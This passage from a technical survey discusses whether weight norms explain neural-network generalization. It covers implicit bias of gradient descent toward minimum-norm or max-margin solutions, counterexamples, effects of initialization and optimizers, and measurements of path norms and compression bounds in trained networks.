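Bartlett and Long's theorem implies that a norm cannot determine the excess risk without further information about the data or the training loss, which is a real limit on what norms can explain. Belkin and colleagues' theorem is harder to classify. A norm that grows with n rules out bounds that are useful only when the norm stays small, but an accurate bound still exists in the junk-feature model, where the squared norm grows almost in proportion to n.

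This defence does not cover the measurements of Nagarajan and Kolter. In the junk-feature model, the bound converges to the noise level because the gap does. On MNIST, the test error fell with more data while the bounds kept rising. The measurements are evidence against these particular combinations of layer norms, though another norm could behave better.

Their linear classifier also raises a difficulty for norm-based explanations, separate from the theorem about uniform convergence. Dividing its weights by 36 gives almost exactly the minimum-norm fit to the labels. Another exact fit uses only the noise coordinates. Its norm is just 6% larger, but it misclassifies half of all new inputs, while the minimum-norm fit misclassifies 0.004%.

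Minimizing the norm selects the better of these two fits, but the standard norm bound barely distinguishes them. The complexity BR/(γ√n) is 0.94 for the accurate classifier and 1.00 for the useless one. Their squared losses on new inputs are also fairly close, at 0.79 and 1.00, because the accurate classifier's outputs are only about 0.11 in size. But those outputs almost always have the right sign, which is all classification requires. So even a norm bound that is nearly exact for squared loss can fail to predict how often a classifier is wrong.

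## Does training find the minimum-norm solution?

A small norm can explain a trained network's generalization only if training ends at a solution with a small norm. Proofs that use the minimum-norm solution as a comparator don't show whether it does, because they bound the training loss without identifying where training ends. Theorists can identify the end point exactly for linear models, but for networks they have weaker theorems and examples where training ends at a norm far above the minimum.

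### Linear regression

For the squared loss L(w) = ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n), gradient descent repeats the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/n)Xᵀ(Xwₜ − y).

Multiplying the errors Xwₜ − y by Xᵀ always gives a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total movement wₜ − w₀ is also such a sum. Multiplying the whole step by X shows what happens to the errors:

Xwₜ₊₁ − y = (I − (η/n)XXᵀ)(Xwₜ − y).

If the inputs are linearly independent, all eigenvalues of XXᵀ are positive. With a small enough η, every component of the error then shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and gradient descent converges to an exact fit w∞. Since w∞ − w₀ is a weighted sum of training inputs, the Pythagoras argument for the minimum-norm formula applies again, with distances measured from w₀ instead of zero. So w∞ is the exact fit nearest w₀. If w₀ = 0, this is the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm.

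In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) extend the argument to a single unit σ(w·x) whose activation function is strictly increasing, such as the sigmoid. The unit outputs y only when w·x equals one particular number, so the weights that fit the data exactly are again the solutions to a set of linear equations. The gradient is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so if training starts from zero and reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest norm. The argument fails for a ReLU because it outputs zero for every negative value of w·x.

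### Linear classification

Under logistic loss, the weights grow forever if a linear classifier can separate the two classes, so training can't minimize their norm. It can still favour a particular direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that from any starting point, with small enough steps,

wₜ = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

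where ŵ is the smallest vector in l2 norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its own class. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of wₜ approaches that of ŵ, which has the largest margin.

The result depends on the exponential tail of the loss. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−score), so an example with a score of 20 contributes about 22,000 times less than one with a score of 10. As all the scores grow, only the examples with the smallest scores still move the weights, and the direction of the weights becomes a positive combination of those examples. Only the direction with the largest margin has this property. Standard margin bounds then apply to the trained classifier, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out. This completes a norm-based explanation of generalization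 for linear classifiers whose margin is large enough.

However, convergence is very slow. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance to the best direction falls only as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Suppose the only training input is (1, 2) with label +1, the loss is e^(−w·x), and training starts at (100, −50). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights at time t are

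(100, −50) + (ln(1 + 5t)/5) × (1, 2).

At t = 1,000,000 the loss is 0.0000002, but the weights are about (103, −44), still at an angle of 86° to the best direction. The angle doesn't fall to 45° until about t = 10¹⁰⁸. Unlike in regression, the starting point doesn't affect the limit, but it can largely determine the result of any run of realistic length. Soudry and colleagues draw the more hopeful practical conclusion that training can keep improving the margin long after the loss has become tiny.

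### Networks without biases

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers and no biases have this property. The normalized margin of such a network is its smallest margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ contains all the weights. Finding the largest normalized margin is equivalent to finding the smallest ‖θ‖ that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This smallest-norm problem is the classification counterpart of minimum-norm interpolation.

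Lyu and Li assume that at some point the training loss becomes low enough to guarantee that every training label is right. They prove that from then on, under gradient flow with exponential loss, the quantity

ln(1/total loss)/‖θ‖^L

never falls. It also approaches the normalized margin, because the example with the smallest margin dominates the loss. Logistic loss and cross-entropy give similar results. For ordinary gradient descent, the proof requires a network whose output is smooth in its weights, which excludes ReLUs.

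The weight norm grows as (ln t)^(1/L), so in a ten-layer network, going from a thousand steps to a million raises the norm by only about 7%. The margin grows slowly too. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data, the normalized margin reached about 0.00018 with a fixed learning rate and 0.0012 with a rate that rose as the loss fell. The margin also kept rising in networks with biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

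Lyu and Li prove that the direction of the weights approaches that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the smallest-norm problem. At a KKT point, no small change in the weights lowers the norm to first order without breaking one of the margin requirements. For a linear classifier the problem is convex, so a KKT point is always the minimum. For a network it might not be, just as a point with zero slope can be a mountain pass instead of a valley floor. The margin may therefore rise without reaching its maximum. Lyu and Li say that a stronger conclusion would require further assumptions.

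Later papers sometimes overstate this theorem. For example, *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* justifies its oracle partly by citing the theorem as proof that gradient flow on ReLU networks converges to a minimum-norm fit.

### KKT points that are not minima

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) constructs a small network for which this stronger claim is false. The network has two hidden ReLU units and no biases, and the training inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. At initialization, the first unit is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither. The second unit therefore has no gradient and never changes. Training drives the loss to zero using only the first unit, whose incoming weights approach the direction (0, 1).

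Scaled to a margin of 1, the limit has incoming weights (0, 2), an output weight of 2 and a squared norm of 8. If each unit handled one input instead, a squared norm of about 3.9 would be enough. The limit isn't even a local minimum of the norm. Giving the second unit incoming weights (0.1, 0) and an output weight of 0.1 makes it active on the first input only. This adds 0.02 to the squared norm but allows the first unit's squared norm to fall by about 0.04.

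The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. If the second coordinate of both inputs is 0.01 instead of ¼, the trained norm is about seven times the minimum. But the starting points that lead to this shortfall also become rarer. With Gaussian starting weights, they occur in about 0.6% of runs for the original inputs and about 0.001% for the modified ones. The example therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that large failures are common.

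A unit that never activates is not the only cause. Vardi and colleagues give an example with four ReLU units, all with nonzero weights at the limit, that also ends at a KKT point that isn't a local minimum. They also identify conditions that rule out failure:

| Network | What the limit is guaranteed to be |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global minimum |
| Linear, two layers, no shared weights, no hidden unit with all incoming weights zero | Global minimum |
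| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights, nonzero input to every hidden unit on every example | Local minimum, possibly not global |
| ReLU, two layers, no further conditions | KKT point only |

The guarantees in the second and third rows fail for convolutional networks, which share weights, and for networks with three or more layers even without shared weights. In one example, each layer multiplies each of two input coordinates by a separate weight, the only training input is (1, 1), and all weights start at 1. The two coordinates stay equal throughout training, although making them slightly unequal would lower the norm. This failure requires an exactly symmetric start, and Vardi and colleagues don't estimate how often random starts lead to failures in deep networks.

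Very wide networks avoid the problem in the two-unit example because some of their units start in every useful direction. Chizat and Bach (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that an infinitely wide two-layer network trained with logistic loss learns a classifier that solves a convex maximum-margin problem. They built on their earlier theorem that an infinitely wide network reaches a global minimum of a convex loss if its starting weights are diverse enough and training converges. The maximum-margin result is the strongest for nonlinear networks that learn their features, but it holds only in the infinite-width limit and doesn't determine how wide a real network has to be.

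### One ReLU unit under squared loss

For regression, training can fail to find the minimum-norm solution even for a single ReLU unit σ(w·x). Vardi and Shamir use three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. Every weight vector w = (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits them exactly, because w·x is negative for the third input and the ReLU outputs 0. Of these vectors, (5, −1, 0) has the smallest norm.

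Gradient flow from zero first raises the second weight. If γ is positive, the output for the third input becomes positive, although its label is 0, and correcting this error pushes the third weight below zero. The second weight later falls towards −1, which switches the unit off for the third input. The third weight then stops changing, because the first two inputs don't affect it. It ends at about −0.04 for γ = 1 and about −0.21 for γ = 5.

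Training can't be explained as minimizing some other function R of the weights either. Different values of γ lead to different end points, but each end point fits the data for every γ. If training chose the fit with the smallest R, then R would have to be equal at all of these points. Vardi and Shamir extend this equality to all nonzero weight vectors by rotating the inputs and rescaling the labels. R would then be constant over those vectors and couldn't select one fit over another.

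But the final norm is close to the minimum, exceeding it by less than 0.1% when γ = 5. Vardi and Shamir also prove that if gradient flow from zero reaches an exact fit, its norm is at most twice the minimum. The distance from the weights to the smallest fit never increases, as in the comparator argument for convex losses, which gives the factor of two. More data can make up for this factor in a statistical guarantee.

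Adding a trainable output weight v makes the unit a minimal two-layer network. Gradient flow then keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so the two layers have almost equal norms if the weights start near zero. Vardi and Shamir show, under an assumption that their simulations support, that no function of the weights can describe any bias of gradient flow beyond this balance. Their factor-of-two guarantee covers only the unit without an output weight.

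### When every norm grows without limit

Approximate minimization can also fail. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied matrix completion, in which an algorithm has to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. Their example is a 2 by 2 matrix with one missing entry:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | missing | 1 |
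| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear network represents the matrix as a product of two or more weight matrices, and gradient flow fits the three known entries. Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that such training, when started near zero, finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Here, that completion has 0 as the missing entry.

The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen prove that if the layers start with suitably matched weights, the determinant never changes sign during training. Suppose it starts positive. Then the missing entry times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1 as training fits the two known 1s. But the bottom-right entry approaches 0. When it reaches 0.01, the missing entry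 must be about 100 or more, and as the loss goes to zero, the missing entry goes to infinity.

Every norm of the matrix therefore also goes to infinity, while the matrix gets closer to having rank one. For example, the matrix with rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01) has rank one and almost fits the data. For many common random starts, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the starting weights are.

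The effect also occurs when the known entry is 0.01 instead of 0. The missing entry still ends at 100 or more, so the Frobenius norm is at least about 70 times the minimum. Razin and Cohen propose that training tends to lower the rank instead of a norm. In their experiments, a related method for arrays with more than two dimensions also tended to find low-rank solutions. This method corresponds to a type of nonlinear network.

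The example is tiny, and its known entries force a choice between low rank and low norm, but it disproves any general theorem that this kind of training keeps some norm close to its minimum. Whether low rank or low norm predicts better depends on the data. If the missing entry is really 0, the low-norm answer is right and the trained network's answer is useless.

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, ask whether any preference of this kind can explain why stochastic gradient descent generalizes. They study stochastic convex optimization, in which the algorithm sees random samples of a convex loss and tries to minimize its average. Their first construction shows that no single penalty, fixed for all data distributions, accounts for the algorithm's generalization. Their second rules out a broad class of penalties, including most based on norms,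 even when the penalty can depend on the distribution. Vardi and Shamir note that such problems are specially crafted, whereas their own example is an ordinary learning task. Still, Dauber and colleagues' constructions show that an algorithm can generalize without minimizing a norm, even when the loss is convex.

### How the starting point changes the norm

When training does minimize a norm, the choice of norm depends on how training starts. Vardi and Shamir report that Woodworth and colleagues showed this in 2020 for diagonal linear networks, which give each input coordinate its own weights. A simple version predicts

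(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + … + (u_d² − v_d²)x_d.

The function is linear, with coefficients βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². If all the weights start at α, every βⱼ starts at zero.

Let gⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βⱼ. Under gradient flow, uⱼ changes at rate −2uⱼgⱼ and vⱼ at rate 2vⱼgⱼ. Each weight therefore grows or shrinks exponentially, and solving the equations gives

βⱼ = α²(e^(sⱼ) − e^(−sⱼ)),

where sⱼ is −4 times the total of gⱼ over training. Since each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so is the vector s. In ordinary linear regression, the coefficients themselves are such a sum.

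If α is large, s stays small and βⱼ is close to 2α²sⱼ. The coefficients are then almost a weighted sum of inputs, so training finds nearly the smallest l2 fit. If α is small, s has to become large, and the exponential magnifies the differences between coordinates. A few coefficients then account for almost the whole fit, as in the smallest l1 fit. For the single training input (1, 2) with y = 5:

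| Starting value α | Coefficients after training | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |

The first row is the fit with the smallest l2 norm, and the last is close to the fit with the smallest l1 norm, (0, 2.5). The data, architecture and algorithm are the same in every row.

Training can also miss the minimum-norm solution when some weights start at exactly zero. Vardi and colleagues consider a diagonal network, in which each coordinate's coefficient is the product of two weights, trained to classify the single input (1, 2). If both weights for the second coordinate start at zero, they never change, and the network uses only the first coordinate. Its coefficients, scaled to a margin of 1, are (1, 0), with an l1 norm of 1, whereas (0, 0.5) achieves the same margin with half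 that norm.

The choice of norm also affects measurements. In *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025), the theory concerns minimum-l_p fits with p above 1 and up to 2, for isotropic Gaussian inputs. Zhang and Louis calculate how other l_r norms of the same fit, with r between 1 and p, change with the sample size n. Once n is large enough for the signal to dominate, norms with r above 2(p − 1) level off. For r below that threshold, they keep growing as

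n^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1))).

With p = 1.9, for example, the l1.9 norm eventually levels off, while the l1 norm grows as n^0.44, so ten times as much data makes it about 2.8 times as large. With smaller samples, all the norms can grow. In experiments with 50,000 parameters and one nonzero true weight, some norms began to level off at about 1,400 examples for p = 1.5, but for p = 1.9 the norms were still growing at the largest sample size. Zhang and Louis then matched each starting scale of a diagonal network to an effective value of p and observed the same patterns after gradient descent. A researcher who sees a norm grow with the training set may therefore only have measured a different norm from the one that training keeps small.

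### How the optimizer changes the norm

The solution that training finds also depends on the update rule. Consider three algorithms that start from zero and take small steps on the same training point. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, with the direction set by the sign of its gradient. The l∞ norm in the table is the size of the largest weight.

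| Algorithm | Exact fit | Norm that this fit minimizes | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | l2 | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | l1 | 0 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | l∞ | 1.67 |

With several training examples and squared loss, only gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the solution with the smallest value of its corresponding norm. For classification, Soudry and colleagues cite earlier proofs that coordinate descent with small steps reaches the largest margin relative to the l1 norm. They also note that switching to Adam, a widely used optimizer, changes which solution training favors.

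Adam averages each weight's gradient over recent steps and divides by its recent typical size. When gradients change slowly, every weight therefore moves by about the same amount, as in sign descent. AdamW adds weight decay as a separate shrinking of the weights. If no weight moves by more than η before the shrinking, and λ is the strength of the decay, the size of each weight satisfies

|new weight| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|old weight| + η.

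Repeating this step brings the size of every weight below 1/λ or arbitrarily close to it, so AdamW limits the l∞ norm. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, replaces each layer's averaged gradient with a matrix whose singular values are all close to 1. By the same calculation, Muon limits the layer's spectral norm to about 1/λ.

These limits are loose. With λ = 0.1, AdamW allows every weight to be as large as 10, and Muon allows each layer to stretch its input up to tenfold. The calculations show that the l2 norm is not the natural measure for every optimizer, but they don't show that training finds the smallest possible l∞ or spectral norm.

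Architecture also affects which solution has the smallest weight norm. Vardi and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Gunasekar and colleagues on L-layer linear networks that reach a given margin with the smallest possible weight norm. A fully connected network of this kind computes the linear function with the smallest l2 norm. A diagonal one computes the function that minimizes the sum of its coefficients' absolute values, each raised to the power 2/L, which favours sparse coefficients more strongly as depth increases. Training finds these solutions only if it reaches the global minimum, and the counterexamples show that it may not.

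### Tests against known minimum-norm fits

In 2023, Park and colleagues knew of no theorem showing that unpenalized training leads a ReLU network to a minimum-norm regression fit, so they trained networks on problems where the minimum-norm fit is known.

In one experiment, Park and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden units to match the absolute value of x at 15 evenly spaced points between 1 and 2 and at the negatives of those points. As in the earlier example with four points, the minimum-norm fits with free biases are all convex and include the absolute value function. They used gradient descent with and without momentum, Adam, and L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature. They also varied the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay.

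Without weight decay, small starting weights led every optimizer close to the absolute value function, which is the minimum-norm fit with the fewest kinks. With starting weights ten times larger, training was faster at first, but the learned functions were often not convex and so did not have the minimum norm. Weight decay restored convexity but made the fit slightly worse. The size of the starting weights and weight decay mattered much more than the choice of optimizer.

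In the other experiment, the target was 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere outside a ball of radius 1, with 3, 15 or 31 input coordinates. Among functions that fit this target and depend only on the distance from the origin, a unique one has the minimum norm. Park and colleagues averaged the trained function over all directions and compared its shape with that of the minimum-norm function. The shapes matched closely even without weight decay, but only after they stretched the minimum-norm function by a factor chosen to make it match, which was 1.05 for 3 coordinates and 2.55 for 15. They justify the stretching by noting that with many coordinates the minimum-norm function is almost zero well inside the ball, so stretching it lowers its norm while hardly worsening the fit. The experiment therefore supports a preference for the shape of a minimum-norm fit, but it doesn't show that training found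 the exact minimum-norm function.

With 31 coordinates, Adam produced a function similar in shape to those from the other optimizers, but its sum of squared weights was about ten times larger. The function also varied more between directions, although mostly where the target is zero. Park and colleagues conclude that Adam's preference for minimum-norm fits is visible in the function but not in the weights. Cancelling or unbalanced hidden units can raise the sum of squared weights without changing the function, so a large weight norm after training is weak evidence that the network computes a complicated function.

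## Measuring norms in trained networks

Researchers have trained many networks and compared their norms with their test errors, because theorems about training do not establish how large the norms of real networks are or whether networks with smaller norms generalize better. Most of these comparisons are evidence against the usual norms as explanations of generalization, but some of the failures have explanations that do not rule out other norms.

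### Ranking networks by their norms

In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues measured four norms and found that all of them were larger for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on true ones. This was early evidence for norm-based explanations of generalization. But random labels are an extreme case, and a measure that distinguishes memorization from learning may still fail to distinguish a network with 5% test error from one with 7%.

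In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks with different settings and tested how well over 40 measures ranked them by generalization gap. A good measure should be larger for networks with larger gaps. Several norm-based measures tended to give the opposite order, with larger norms in the networks that generalized better.

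An average over all pairs can also make a measure look better than it is, as Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020. Suppose a measure orders 95% of pairs correctly when the networks differ in training set size, but only 30% when they differ in learning rate. If three quarters of the pairs differ in training set size and the rest in learning rate, the measure orders 79% of all pairs correctly. But it does worse than chance on learning rates, so it can't explain why one learning rate generalizes better than another. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that a measure should work in every setting, not just on average.

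Measures can easily rank networks that differ in training set size. Most measures contain a factor of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and test error usually falls with more data too. Even a parameter count divided by √n then ranks these networks correctly, although it is the same for true and random labels. Rankings also ignore how much a measure changes, so a measure can rank networks perfectly even if it rises a millionfold when the error rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

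### Path norms of a ResNet-50

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, varied one training setting at a time and checked whether a measure's value changed much more than the test error did. They focused mainly on the path norm, which many researchers regard as the strongest norm-based measure for ReLU networks. Gonon and colleagues extended the path norm to modern architectures in 2023.

To compute their version of the path norm, they square every weight, feed the network an input of all ones, add up the outputs, divide by n and take the square root. This sums products of squared weights, whereas the path norm in the 2015 bound for two-layer networks uses the absolute values of the weights.

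They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 50 layers, on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, without early stopping.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Size of the path norm | Trend with more data |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | Falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

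Test error barely differed between the three set-ups. The factor of 1/√n accounts for only a 22-fold fall between 100 and 50,000 examples, so most of the fall in the last row must come from the weights. Dividing the path norm by the margin shifted the curves but did not remove the differences between set-ups.

The path norm also kept changing after the networks fitted their training data. With SGD, the network first classified every training image correctly after about 27 passes through the data, and its path norm then slowly declined from around 500. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network reached this point after about 114 passes, and its path norm kept rising, from about 0.01 early in training to 1. Zhang and Louis suggest that cross-entropy keeps increasing the size of the outputs after an exact fit, and that Adam amplifies this drift while SGD with momentum dampens it.

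Adding label noise makes a task harder, so a good norm-based measure should increase with the noise. Zhang and Louis trained networks on a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST with 10,000 images and found that the learning rate determined whether the path norm rose or fell. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as they corrupted more labels. At a rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. Changing Adam's learning rate tenfold also reversed the trend.

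They also trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images after shuffling the pixels of each image with an independent random permutation, which removes nearly everything a network could learn.

| Images | Optimizer | Test error | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD with momentum | 2.2% | 2,980 |
| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | SGD with momentum | 46.0% | 117 |
| Shuffled | Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 |

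For both optimizers, the path norm fell when the test error rose almost to chance level. The table uses the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy. At the checkpoint with the best accuracy, Adam's path norm instead rises from 0.02 to 0.08. On the original images, Adam has both the lower path norm and the lower error, so the path norm ranks the two optimizers correctly. But their path norms differ by a factor of 17,000 and their errors by 0.6 percentage points.

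### Networks with nearly equal test error

These examples are a few striking cases, so Zhang and Louis also computed how much each measure typically varies. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, combining seven learning rates, two optimizers and two stopping rules, with eight random seeds for each combination. Within each dataset and architecture, they took all pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and found the median ratio between the two runs' values of each measure. The table shows the median of these ratios over the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

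| Measure | Typical ratio between runs |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 |
| Frobenius norms relative to spectral norms | 1.14 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.23 |
| l2 norm of all weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm divided by the margin | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | About 10²⁸ |

The path norm's typical ratio of 2.9 is far smaller than the millionfold differences for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST was among the worst cases, with a typical ratio of about 5, or 51 when test errors were allowed to differ by up to five points. The ratio was only 1.3 for Network-in-Network, a smaller architecture, on CIFAR-10. Most of the variation in the path norm came from the training settings rather than the random seeds.

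The product of spectral norms varies so much because small differences multiply across layers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the typical ratio was about 10²³, which corresponds to a factor of about 3 in each of the 50 layers.

The parameter count is a stable measure, but it can't explain differences between runs of the same architecture because it is the same for all of them. Zhang and Louis treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure.

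### How normalization layers make the norm arbitrary

Some of this instability comes from normalization layers, which most modern image-recognition networks contain. These layers rescale each unit's signal to a standard size. Doubling the weights into a unit doubles its signal, and the normalization layer then undoes the doubling. If this holds for every trained layer, the network is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all its weights θ by any positive number c leaves its function unchanged.

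The norm of a scale-invariant network's weights gives no information about which function the network computes. No exact fit has minimum norm, because halving its weights gives another exact fit with half the norm.

Training does determine a particular norm, but different training runs can pass through the same functions at different norms. In a scale-invariant network, the gradient of the loss L at cθ is 1/c times the gradient at θ, since a step of a given length changes the direction of a longer vector less. A learning rate c² times as large compensates for this:

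cθ − c²η∇L(cθ) = c(θ − η∇L(θ)).

So if one run starts with weights c times as large as another's and uses a learning rate c² times as large, its weights stay c times as large at every step, and the two runs compute the same functions.

The same reasoning applies to weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. A run without weight decay computes the same functions as a run with it if the learning rate of the run without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ)² at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the learning rate grows by 0.01% per step. After 100,000 steps, the weights of the run without weight decay are 148 times as large as those of the other run, although both networks make the same predictions.

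Zhang and Louis proved an exact equivalence of this kind for SGD with momentum, building on Li and Arora (2019). They then trained a scale-invariant, fully connected network on MNIST with learning rates that grew at different speeds. The path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed. This is their cleanest experiment because the theorem guarantees that the change in norm is unrelated to the function the network computes.

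### Why a norm can grow or level off with more data

Scale invariance explains why the size of a norm can be arbitrary, but not why its trend with more data can change direction. To explain the change in direction, Zhang and Louis point to their theorem on linear regression, which shows that the l_r norm of the minimum-l_p fit levels off with more data if r is above 2(p − 1) and keeps growing if r is below that.

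A simplified version of the argument shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose one true weight equals 1, all others are zero, and the inputs are isotropic with little label noise. Let s_j be the sum, over the n training examples, of coordinate j times the label. This sum is about n for the true coordinate and a random number of size about √n for each of the others. In the minimum-l_p fit, the size of weight j is roughly proportional to |s_j|^(1/(p − 1)).

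For p = 1.5 this power is 2. The true coordinate's weight is then proportional to n² and each of the others to n, a ratio of n to 1. With enough data the true weight settles near 1, so the other weights are each of order 1/n. The theorem lets the number of parameters grow in proportion to n, so there are of order n of these small weights. Together they contribute

(n × (1/n)^r)^(1/r) = n^(1/r − 1)

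to the l_r norm, up to constants. At r = 1, which is the threshold 2(p − 1), the exponent is zero and the contribution stays constant. For larger r it shrinks. The theorem covers values of r from 1 to p, so for p = 1.5 every norm it covers stops growing.

For larger p, the small weights shrink more slowly. At p = 1.9 they are of order n^(−0.56), so n of them sum to order n^0.44, which is the growth rate of the l1 norm in the earlier example. The l1.9 norm of the same fits levels off. Their test error does not depend on which norm a researcher measures.

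The calculation also gives the sample size at which this behaviour begins. A coordinate's contribution to fitting the labels is its weight times its total, which for p = 1.5 is the cube of the total. This cube is n³ for the true coordinate and about n^1.5 for each of the d others, so the true coordinate contributes more than all the others combined once n exceeds d^(2/3). For 50,000 parameters, this threshold is about 1,400 examples, which is where norms began to level off in the experiments. With fewer examples and a fixed number of parameters, every l_r norm grows as √n.

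In a diagonal linear network, the learning rate alone can change how the norm varies with sample size. Zhang and Louis started such a network close to zero, which favours sparse fits, and gave it a target with a single nonzero weight. Without label noise, the l1.1 norm levelled off quickly and the learning rate made almost no difference. With strong noise, the norm grew over the whole range of sample sizes at a learning rate of 0.1, but at 0.001 it rose and then fell towards a plateau. They suggest that large steps on noisy data act like random jitter, which spreads weight over irrelevant coordinates and so raises the effective value of p.

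Zhang and Louis suggest, by analogy, that the optimizer and learning rate may shift the effective p of a ResNet-50 in a similar way, which would explain why its path norm falls steadily in one set-up and changes direction in another. The theorem assumes squared loss and a number of parameters that grows with the data, whereas the ResNet-50 is a classifier of fixed size. Nobody has identified the norm, if any, that its training minimizes.

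### Compression bounds

If norms are unreliable, other measures might explain generalization better. Compression bounds use the number of bits needed to describe a network. There are at most 2^b networks with a description of b bits, so a guarantee only has to hold for that many networks at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, each of them has an error rate of at most its training error plus

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

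For 240 bits, 18,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 7 percentage points.

Ordinary networks take millions of bits to describe, so researchers apply the bound to a compressed network. Bazinet and colleagues extend the bound to the original network by measuring how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled images. If the compressed network is wrong at most 20% of the time and the two disagree on at most 15% of images, the original network is wrong at most 35% of the time.

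Those are roughly Bazinet and colleagues' figures for the ResNet18 whose norm bound was vacuous and whose test error was about 6%. Using a PAC-Bayes bound for a randomized network instead of the compressed one lowered the guarantee to 28%. These guarantees are informative but do little to explain why the network generalizes. The compressed network had already trained on half of the training images, and the description, about 0.03 kilobytes, covered only what it learned from the rest. Bazinet and colleagues note that this second stage improved the network only marginally, if at all, so the guarantee resembles a test of a finished network on fresh images. Their tightest guarantee, 17%, does not depend on complexity. They obtained it by training a second network on a random subset of the data and testing it on the remainder.

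Zhang and Louis make a related criticism of the compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the complexity term hardly changed on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most of the bound's value therefore came from the compressed network's errors on its training data. The original networks make almost no training errors, so such a bound mainly measures how well the compression works.

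### How often random weights fit the data

The marginal-likelihood bound does not depend on the trained weights at all. Suppose we draw the weights of an architecture at random and check whether the resulting network classifies every training example correctly. Let P be the probability that it does. For two classes, the error rate ε of a random function that fits the data satisfies, with high probability,

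−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + a confidence term)/(n − 1).

If the architecture tends to produce functions that fit the data, P is larger and the bound is smaller. If the labels are decided by coin tosses, each additional example roughly halves P, so ln(1/P) is about n ln 2 and the bound is about one half, the error rate of guessing.

For a fully connected network trained on 10,000 MNIST images, the bound was 14.2%, compared with a test error of about 3%. The bound stayed at 14.2% when Zhang and Louis permuted the pixels of every image in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network. When they shuffled each image's pixels independently, the bound rose to 53.2% and the test error to about 49%. The bound also increased with label noise and with the difficulty of the dataset, from MNIST to Fashion-MNIST to CIFAR-10. With more data, it fell at roughly the same rate as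 the test error.

A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights did much worse on this last comparison, with nearly identical values for ResNet-50 on the three datasets. The measure combines the squared l2 norm of the weights with the amount of noise they can tolerate, and it is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm.

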